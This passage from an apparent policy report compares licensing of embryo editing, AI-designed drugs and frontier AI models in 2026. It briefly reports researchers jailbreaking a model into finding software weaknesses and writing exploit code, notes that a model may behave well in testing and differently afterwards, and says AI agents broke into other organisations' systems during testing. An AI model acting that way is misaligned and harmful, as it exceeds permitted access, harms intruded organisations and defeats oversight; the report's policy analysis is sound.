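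These are good reasons to refuse a trial today, but weaker reasons for barring the FDA from reviewing the evidence. *Letter to the Editor*, a comment on the clause, argues that the agency would refuse permission anyway until someone demonstrated safety, and that the clause mainly lets Congress avoid the subject. That is probably right about the near term. But the FDA's standards cover safety and effectiveness, which gives it little basis for refusing a safe edit over its possible effects on society. People who object mainly to enhancement therefore have a reason to want Congress to keep the decision.

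### Britain licensed a technique that the clause blocks

The clause also applied to a treatment with a stronger medical case. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have a few genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors put the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter can pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the change is heritable. SP Foundation's *Why Democrats reopened the debate about germline gene editing* (2019) reports that American researchers hoped to use the technique against diseases that affect 1,000 to 4,000 US births a year. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen suggested exempting it from the clause, which would have let the FDA judge it directly.

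Britain approved the technique in 2015, the year Congress blocked it. Brown University (2016) described the British process as a roadmap for other regulators. A British regulator decides on each patient separately, and by July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. Progress has been slow, but researchers can now follow the health of these eight children. No children have been born from licensed trials in the United States. John Zhang, a New York doctor, instead carried out the procedure in Mexico, where it led to a birth in 2016.

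### He Jiankui and the new companies

A ban also depends on enforcement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no clear penalty. The editing was poor, and one twin probably gained no resistance because she still had a normal copy of the target gene. Doctors already had a safe way to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. A court found that the team had forged ethics documents and sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

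For several years afterwards, no American company publicly proposed to make edited babies. In the summer of 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company to do so, first called Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the rules. Two other companies, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, emerged around the same time, and Preventive raised about $30 million. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, which Tie blamed on a conflict between its founders. Her next company, Origin Genomics, promised to work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its methods on cells in New York by September.

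Others have looked abroad. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has discussed trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, a founder of another company, thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". Both estimates could be right, since Berry's is for how soon someone could attempt it.

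### Investment and research under each regime

AquaBounty's investors kept funding the company for more than two decades because approval was always possible. The company knew roughly what to study, and the FDA had to write rules to handle its case that later applicants could use. The delay cost AquaBounty money and probably deterred other firms.

The embryo clause spared companies a long and expensive application, but it also means they can't ask the FDA what evidence would be enough, including how many animal generations to study and how to test for uneven editing. Laboratory research continued anyway. It is legal with private money, although a separate budget provision denies it federal funds.

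Investors put far more money into editing the cells of patients after birth, which the FDA does license. It approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Editing patients would probably have come first even without the clause, because a mistake in a patient's blood cells doesn't pass to their children. Worse tools and He Jiankui's recent conviction also help explain the lack of embryo-editing companies before 2025. The clause was still in force when the new companies raised their money, but Congress has to renew it every year, so investors can bet that it will one day lapse.

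If that happened, the companies would still need an IND, and some would need a different editing tool. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable changes in humans.

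## AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug companies now use AI to choose which protein a drug should act on and to design the molecule, work that used to take several years. Regulators still require the same trials. The most advanced drug for which generative AI did both jobs is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. Insilico took about 18 months to find a target and settle on a molecule, but any regulator's approval will probably come ten or eleven years after the project began.

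### Rentosertib from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it, and patients often die within a few years. Insilico's software searched genetic data and published research for proteins involved in scarring and picked out an enzyme called TNIK. A second program then generated candidate molecules to block it.

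| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | February to November 2021 | 9 months |
| Early safety trials | November 2021 to early 2023 | About 14 months |
| Phase 2a trial | Mid-2023 to November 2024 | About 17 months |
| Gap before the next trial | November 2024 to September 2026 | 22 months |
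| Phase 3 trial and review (forecast) | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

Bessemer Venture Partners' *Building biology native data infrastructure for the AI era* reports that Insilico's team screened only 78 molecules, instead of the usual thousands, and spent less than 10% of the average cost per approved drug. This comparison overstates AI's savings, because the average includes the cost of clinical trials and of all the drugs that failed in them, and Insilico had not yet paid for any trials.

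In the Phase 2a trial, 71 Chinese patients received a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath, an amount that falls as the lungs scar. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

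Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat them for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The disease is rare, so each hospital will enrol only about seven patients on average. The main measure is again lung capacity, so researchers don't have to wait for enough deaths to compare survival. American patients may wait longer than Chinese ones because the FDA has been reluctant to approve drugs tested only in China.

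The longest completed step was the 22 months between the Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient, when nobody was taking the drug in a new trial. During that time, Insilico had to plan the Phase 3 trial, agree on it with regulators and pay for it. The company also sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in that period. It's unclear how much of the gap was due to regulators.

### Zasocitinib, and what counts as AI-designed

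Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to approval. Nearly 3,000 people took part in its Phase 3 trials, and the FDA accepted the application under priority review, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a decision is due in mid-March 2027. In a separate trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively and how long each drug works in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026).

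People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI-designed drug. The biotech company Nimbus developed it with the software firm Schrödinger, whose programs use physics simulations to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Machine learning extended those calculations to many more molecules. Some analysts therefore call it the first AI-designed drug to complete Phase 3. Others object that the main tool was simulation and that no AI system chose the target. Insilico calls its own Phase 3 trial the first for a drug driven by "generative" AI, a description that excludes zasocitinib.

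Companies already knew that blocking zasocitinib's target, TYK2, helps people with psoriasis, because deucravacitinib, which blocks the same target, had been on sale since 2022. Zasocitinib's success would show that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib is a harder test of AI. Nobody had shown that blocking its target, TNIK, would help people with lung scarring, and many drugs fail because the target turns out not to matter enough in patients.

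### Success rates and failures

A Boston Consulting Group analysis found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase 1. ProMarket compares this 80 to 90% success rate with a historical norm of about half. The advantage is smaller if the FDA's figures are used, since they show about 70% of drugs moving on from Phase 1. Many of the 24 also acted on familiar targets, so researchers already knew something about the risks.

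In the same analysis, only ten molecules had completed Phase 2, and four of them succeeded. That is close to the usual rate for conventional drugs, though ten drugs are too few to show a modest improvement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also warns that the early advantage may not last in later trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

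Several well-known AI drug projects have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get past an early trial. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed to beat a placebo in 2023, and Exscientia dropped its leading cancer drug the same year. In 2025 Recursion abandoned a drug for a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit faded.

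Recursion had better results that December with a drug for an inherited condition that can lead to colon cancer. The company called them the "first clinical validation" of its AI platform, Axios reports. But Takeda had originally developed the drug, and Recursion's software found a new use for it rather than designing it.

If AI raised the success rate in Phase 1 from 50% to 85% and changed nothing else, a new drug's chance of approval would rise from about 8% to 13%. That assumes the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 do as well afterwards as the others, which is doubtful if AI mainly produces safe molecules aimed at the wrong targets.

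### Cutting discovery from five years to one

Suppose discovery takes 5 years, and trials and review take 8. The 8 years are close to the 8.3-year median that OpenAI gives for clinical development in a policy document.

| | Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Share under licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years | 62% |
| Fast discovery | 1 year | 8 years | 9 years | 89% |
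| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 100% |
| Trials and review halved instead | 5 years | 4 years | 9 years | 44% |

Cutting discovery time by 80% shortens the total by only 31%. Halving the time spent on trials and review would save just as much. Once discovery takes a year, a perfect AI system could save only one more year unless it also shortened the later stages.

Faster discovery can also change the order in which drugs arrive, even if the rules stay the same. Suppose a drug to prevent dementia needs 2 years of discovery and 10 of trials, while a psoriasis pill needs 8 years of discovery and 5 of trials. If work on both starts now, the dementia drug arrives after 12 years and the pill after 13. If AI cuts discovery to 1 year for each, the dementia drug takes 11 years and the pill takes 6. The pill then arrives first because the order depends almost entirely on the length of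 the trials.

This would strengthen the bias towards short trials that Budish and colleagues found in cancer research. Psoriasis patients can have clear skin in 16 weeks, but a trial of a drug to prevent dementia may have to follow healthy people for years.

### Ten times as many candidates

AI also increases the number of drugs waiting for a trial. By September 2025, companies had put 75 AI-derived drugs or vaccines into trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). The drug developer Formation Bio reports in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. The company has a commercial interest in making trials more efficient.

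Suppose companies now produce 100 candidates a year and can test all of them. If AI multiplies the candidates by ten and trial capacity only doubles, companies will produce 1,000 a year and be able to test 200. If the other 800 waited their turn each year, the backlog would reach 4,000 after five years, enough to fill all available trials for the next 20 years. In practice, companies would abandon most of these candidates.

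Whoever picks the 200 would largely decide which medicines arrive first and which never arrive. In the United States, this would mostly be companies and investors, because they choose how to use the limited supply of patients, hospitals, experienced staff and money. They tend to prefer drugs with short trials and high prices. The FDA would have a smaller role, since it has no quota for trials and must respond to every investigational new drug application (IND) within 30 days.

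A government could change the order by paying for trials. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidates are vaccines and antivirals against possible pandemics. If trials were assigned at random, about ten of the 50 would get one. Guaranteeing all 50 a trial would use a quarter of the capacity and displace about 40 other drugs. When every candidate could be tested, the same policy would have displaced no other drugs but also changed much less.

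The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who is optimistic about AI in biology, argued in October 2026 that "drug abundance" would make the industry's productivity problems worse. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, reaches a similar conclusion on biological grounds and compares AI drug companies to sports cars waiting at a slow toll booth. If companies pay to develop many more candidates and the number of approvals barely rises, each approval costs more. That would change if AI could predict which candidates will work in patients, because testing the best fifth would be far better than testing a random fifth, but Phase 2 results so far give little reason to think AI can make that prediction.

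According to Primack and Rychlewski, AI advocates had recently argued that slowing the development of the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines. There are already more plausible drug candidates than trials to test them, so the delay would be small unless the next models were better at choosing drug targets. In that case it would be much larger, because more of the drugs in trials would succeed.

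### How much of the eight years does the law add?

A careful company would run some trials even without a licence requirement, so the law can't account for all eight years. Treatment in rentosertib's Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials adds up to only 64 weeks, but the two trials and the gap between them will take at least five years. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients, making the drug, raising money and planning, and many of these tasks would be necessary even without a regulator.

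No good measurement of the law's share exists, but a rough estimate is possible. The FDA's review takes about ten months, and preparing applications to the regulator's standards might add another year. Running larger or longer trials than a careful company would choose might add one more. On those assumptions, the law adds about three of the eight years, and a careful company would spend the other five even without it. A less careful company would spend fewer, as many sellers of dietary supplements do.

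Faster discovery would shorten the total from 13 years to nine, so those same three years of delay would grow from 23% of the wait to 33%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about the later stages. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. He expects drugs that work very well to get through faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

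The statistics support part of this argument. A trial typically needs about 400 patients in each group to detect a small benefit, equal to a fifth of the normal variation between patients. If the benefit is four times as large, 25 in each group are enough. The smaller trial can enroll its patients much faster, but if it measures the outcome at 52 weeks, it must still follow each patient for that long. With 25 people taking the drug, it also has only a 22% chance of including anyone who gets a side effect that affects one patient in 100. A regulator could approve the drug and watch for such effects afterwards, or require a larger safety study, which would use up much of the time saved.

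Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, expects regulation and trials to hold medicine back more than ever. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) says trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. For decades, the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell while scientific tools improved enormously. Teslo also cites a baby known as KJ, whom doctors treated with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. The scientists know how to make such treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulatory requirements, make this hard to do.

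The long decline in productivity is good evidence that better laboratory tools don't automatically produce more medicines. But the decline has eased in the last decade, and Teslo gives two of the reasons. Genetics helped companies choose better targets, which fits Amodei's argument. Companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence, which fits Teslo's own argument. Amodei could be right about a few very effective drugs and Teslo about most of the others.

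Slow trials may also slow the improvement of AI systems. Teslo points out that trials produce data from human patients, which future models need and can't get from more computing power. The Chinese investment blogger 贝叶斯之美 (2026) makes the related argument that the main limit on AI in medicine is how quickly models can learn from experiments and patients. The designers of a drug that enters Phase 1 today may not learn until 2029 whether they chose the right target.

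Faster discovery may also create pressure to weaken the standard of proof. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will ask for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for permission to skip traditional tests of effectiveness. A good computer prediction might justify testing one drug before another, but the Phase 2 record of four successes out of ten is a strong reason not to accept a prediction in place of a trial.

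### The Expedited IND Pilot

The US government is trying to speed up the steps before and during Phase 1. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. The official who wrote it, Karim Mikhail, blames unclear requirements, ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and slow enrolment for the difference, which biology can't explain. Companies also send the FDA more data than it needs because they fear the agency will put their trials on hold. Two years is the upper end for American trials, while nine months is a single figure for China, so the typical difference is probably smaller than 15 months.

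In September 2026 the FDA (2026) launched the Expedited IND Pilot to shorten this stage. Under the usual procedure, a company has one advisory meeting with the agency, typically when its application is nearly complete. The period from that meeting to the final application averages more than a year, according to Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*

Companies in the pilot work with an outside institution, such as a university hospital or a contract research firm, whose experts advise them on the animal data, the manufacturing and the trial plan. The company sends the FDA each part of its application when it is ready, and the agency comments before the next part arrives. The 30-day review period begins when the last part arrives, but the FDA may clear the trial before the period ends because reviewers have already seen the rest. The ethics review takes place alongside the FDA's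 review instead of after it.

FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) says the agency alone, not the outside experts, will decide whether a trial can begin. The agency also expects companies to pay the experts' institutions directly once the pilot ends, which would give these advisers a reason to please their clients. The FDA asked the public how to keep the advice independent. In its reply, *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the non-profit National Center for Health Research opposed the pilot as proposed, though it thought such partnerships could improve applications.

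Companies had until 30 October to apply, and the FDA aims to choose the participants by 18 December, so there are no results yet. BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials* reports that the health department hopes its wider reforms will shorten early trial timelines by up to a year. Saving a full year would cut the nine-year total by 11%.

A faster route into Phase 1 does not increase the number of patients available for Phases 2 and 3. If the pilot works and AI supplies many more candidates, more drugs will reach Phase 2 and compete for the same hospitals and patients. In comments on the pilot, academics at the USC Schaeffer Center urged the FDA to combine it with reforms to the later stages.

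## Government review of AI models before release in the United States

No American law requires a licence for an AI model, although a drug that the model designs needs one before anyone can sell it. In June 2026 the federal government began to influence the release of the most capable models. Its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw a model for 19 days, and OpenAI postponed the general release of one of its own models by 13 days at the government's request. The administration calls its review voluntary, but critics on the left and the right call it licensing in practice.

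### Executive Order 14409

The government took notice when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered. Because the test measures only hacking, it could miss a model whose main danger is helping people make biological weapons.

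Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for the covered models. A participating company gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. This is a modest form of sequencing, because defenders get time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model.

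The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The same section of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A commentary in Just Security, an online legal journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to base it on.

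The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Tech Policy Press asks what happens when the review period ends. A drug company can start its first human trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but the order has no such rule.

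### How long each model was held

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
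| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

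Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, but the government has not published the evidence for its side.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests for programming help more often. An older model answers the blocked requests instead.

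OpenAI's delay was shorter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day. General release followed 13 days later.

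OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making it routine. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much those changes improved safety, or whether OpenAI would have made some of them anyway.

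A delay of two or three weeks is short compared with the years a drug spends in trials, but the leading AI companies release rival models so close together that it can change their order. If the government had restricted only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 would have been generally available five days before Fable 5 returned. The government actually delayed both, and Fable 5 still reached the public first.

### Is this licensing?

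The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's separate steps amount to a licensing system. It says the president now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic also serve as a threat to any other company that might refuse a request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours new technology, reached a similar conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get permission.

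The administration denies that it approves models before release. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model and to whom. But in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

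The administration is right about the text of the order, since a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. But the government showed with Fable 5 that it can take a model off the market within three days of its release. Any company with a similar model now has a strong reason to consult the government before releasing it. The result is closer to a discretionary veto than to a licensing regime. Companies may find this harder to plan for, because an applicant for a licence at least knows that it needs one and roughly what evidence to collect.

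The framework has not made the requirements any clearer to outsiders. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that it was complete, and the White House discussed it with more than ten companies the next day. Only those companies would see the details, according to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for its standards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

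Keeping the framework secret helps the companies that attended the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Officials also said at the meeting that they would not, for now, test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exemption is strange on safety grounds. Checking before release matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off.

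In October the White House and several leading companies also published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing these models unanswered.

### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

A law could replace this arrangement with formal approval, as for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell examined that idea two years before the order. Under what they call approval regulation, the results of required tests determine whether a company may proceed. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, knows which harms to look for, can tell whether the tests took place, and would notice most attempts to sell a new drug without permission. They found that AI did not yet meet these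 conditions.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but developers and their customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a regulator would have to decide whether they need one approval or two, and whether the new classifier made Fable 5 a new product. Evidence about different AI systems is also harder to combine than evidence from thousands of patients who took the same pill.

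Regulators also don't know all the harms to test for. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. AI regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm they can name, and there may be other harms that nobody has thought of. In red teaming, the usual method, testers try to make a model misbehave, so they mostly find problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

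Even a known harm can be hard to measure. Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is (a jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

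The third difficulty is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can use it at once. 高 reports that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented this. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval earlier, for example before a large training run or before operating a large data centre.

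Enforcement would need many more inspectors. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks give regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclose much less, and some could move to countries with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out could notice an undeclared project. The expense may also keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Drug regulation developed over most of a century. Under a 1906 law, the US government could act only against drugs already on sale. It gained the power to block new ones in the 1930s. Regulators could similarly learn from lighter AI rules, such as a duty to report test results and accidents. International competition need not weaken the rules, since European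 drug regulators began with looser standards than the FDA and later tightened them.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach works only if society can survive the mistakes it learns from. Congress strengthened the drug laws after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. A comparable AI disaster might be much harder to recover from.

### The dispute over an approval agency

Some of the companies that would need approval support it. Anthropic wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. After the Fable 5 episode, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all the leading developers. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, so Anthropic's position is partly in its own interest. But a developer has little reason to delay a launch for extra tests if its rivals don't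 have to, and a common rule would remove that problem.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the plan. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test whether they could deceive people or help with cyber or biological attacks. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, at which point the scheme would amount to licensing.

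The Council's experts think such a body could work, but they see problems with its design. An AI evaluator that the industry pays for could be compromised, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Testers currently see only what each company chooses to show them. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the company may change the model the next week.

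The libertarian Cato Institute opposes requiring government approval before AI models are released. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that an agency with this power would come to serve the companies it regulates, or punish those the government dislikes. Punishment is a particular concern with AI because people use it to write and publish, so a government could use approval to control what they say. Londoño still considers the present arrangement worse than an "FDA for AI" in some respects. A formal agency would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged danger from the press.

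These complaints about secrecy are convincing, but a good statute could resolve most of them, so they are a weaker argument against formal approval. The fear of political interference is harder to answer, because even the FDA, which works under a detailed statute, faced that suspicion over its national priority vouchers. Londoño and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to write the rules. The Center would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

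### Using a model before its release

A rule on release does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to invent things. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in June, but a government review postpones the release to July. The company's researchers can still use the model from January. If it helps them design a new battery in March, the review has not delayed the battery, but it has lengthened the company's head start over everyone else from five months to six.

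One outside tester had such a head start with GPT-5.6, having used it "for months" by the time of its general release. The government's request added 13 days to the wait. OpenAI also used its own models to search GPT-5.6's safeguards for flaws before the public could use the model.

The export controls went further than a rule on release, because they also restricted some internal research. They covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But they applied to people of particular nationalities, so the company's American staff could have continued their research.

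To control what developers do with their own models, a government would have to regulate training or internal use, which would be legally difficult. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how to constrain dangerous AI, lists unsettled questions about such policies, including how the law should treat software as a form of expression.

Review before release can still slow invention outside the AI companies, where most scientists and engineers work, because they can't use a model until its developer releases it. A long enough review would also reduce the developer's income, leaving less money to train the next model. During the review, the developer and its approved partners would have the best chance of inventing things first. Some of those inventions, such as drugs, would need their own licences.

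## Which design features made licensing effective

Licensing can be effective at keeping harmful products off the market, holding a product back until someone has tested it, or changing which technology arrives first. The table compares five cases.

| Feature | US drugs | US reactors before 1989 | Engineered salmon | Edited embryos | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant must prove the case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No applications allowed | No |
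| Companies can't ignore the market | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product easy to recognise and inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Early stages yield evidence | Yes | Little | Some | No | Little |
| Rules settled before companies invest | Mostly | No | No | Only a ban | No |
| Deadline for review | Since 1992 | A target, often missed | None that worked | None | 30 days, voluntary |
| Regulator can withdraw approval | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes | Not after a birth | Not once people have copied the model |
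| Exemption for the state's own use | No | For some reactors | No | No | Government gets early access |

US drug approval did well at keeping harmful products off the market and at making companies test their products. The federal budget clause on embryo editing has kept American clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but it gives companies little reason to run the tests that might one day justify such a pregnancy. Reactor licensing probably helped coal, and the review of genetically engineered salmon let a glowing aquarium fish reach customers first, though nobody designed either regime to do so.

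### Control over the market

When the applicant has to prove its case, as with drugs, the regulator withholds approval while doubt remains. AI models can be released by default, even if there are doubts about them. A regulator that is short of staff therefore delays drugs but lets AI models be released.

The burden of proof has little force if a company can sell elsewhere. Few drug companies can afford to give up the American market, and AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI, argues that control over entry to this market gives the FDA most of its power. A big technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a drug company that is refused approval can't sell its drug there. Embryo-editing companies have more choice, and some have already looked at the United Arab Emirates and Honduras. American electricity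 companies were somewhere in between, because they couldn't move their customers abroad but could build coal plants instead of reactors.

A regulator also has to know what it is regulating. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and at Vogtle inspectors could compare the steel in the foundations with the approved design. The boundaries of the AI industry are much less clear. The AI Now Institute asks whether Walmart is an AI company because it builds AI systems for its own use. It also notes that the US government's main threshold for scrutiny, based on the computing power used in training, excluded every model operating in 2024.

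The FDA has a partial solution for medical software that changes after approval. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, a software company can submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new approval. The same arrangement for AI would help with a developer's planned updates, but not when a customer retrains the model for another purpose.

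Exempting the state's own projects from licensing can speed up a technology that officials want, as it did for the small reactors that the US energy department authorised itself. Covid-19 vaccines had no such exemption in the United States, so the government had to wait for the FDA to authorise them before using doses it had already paid for. An exemption can also affect which technologies arrive first, and the effect can last for decades. For example, the Navy's choice of water cooling for its submarines gave light-water reactors their early lead.

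### Evidence before the main expense

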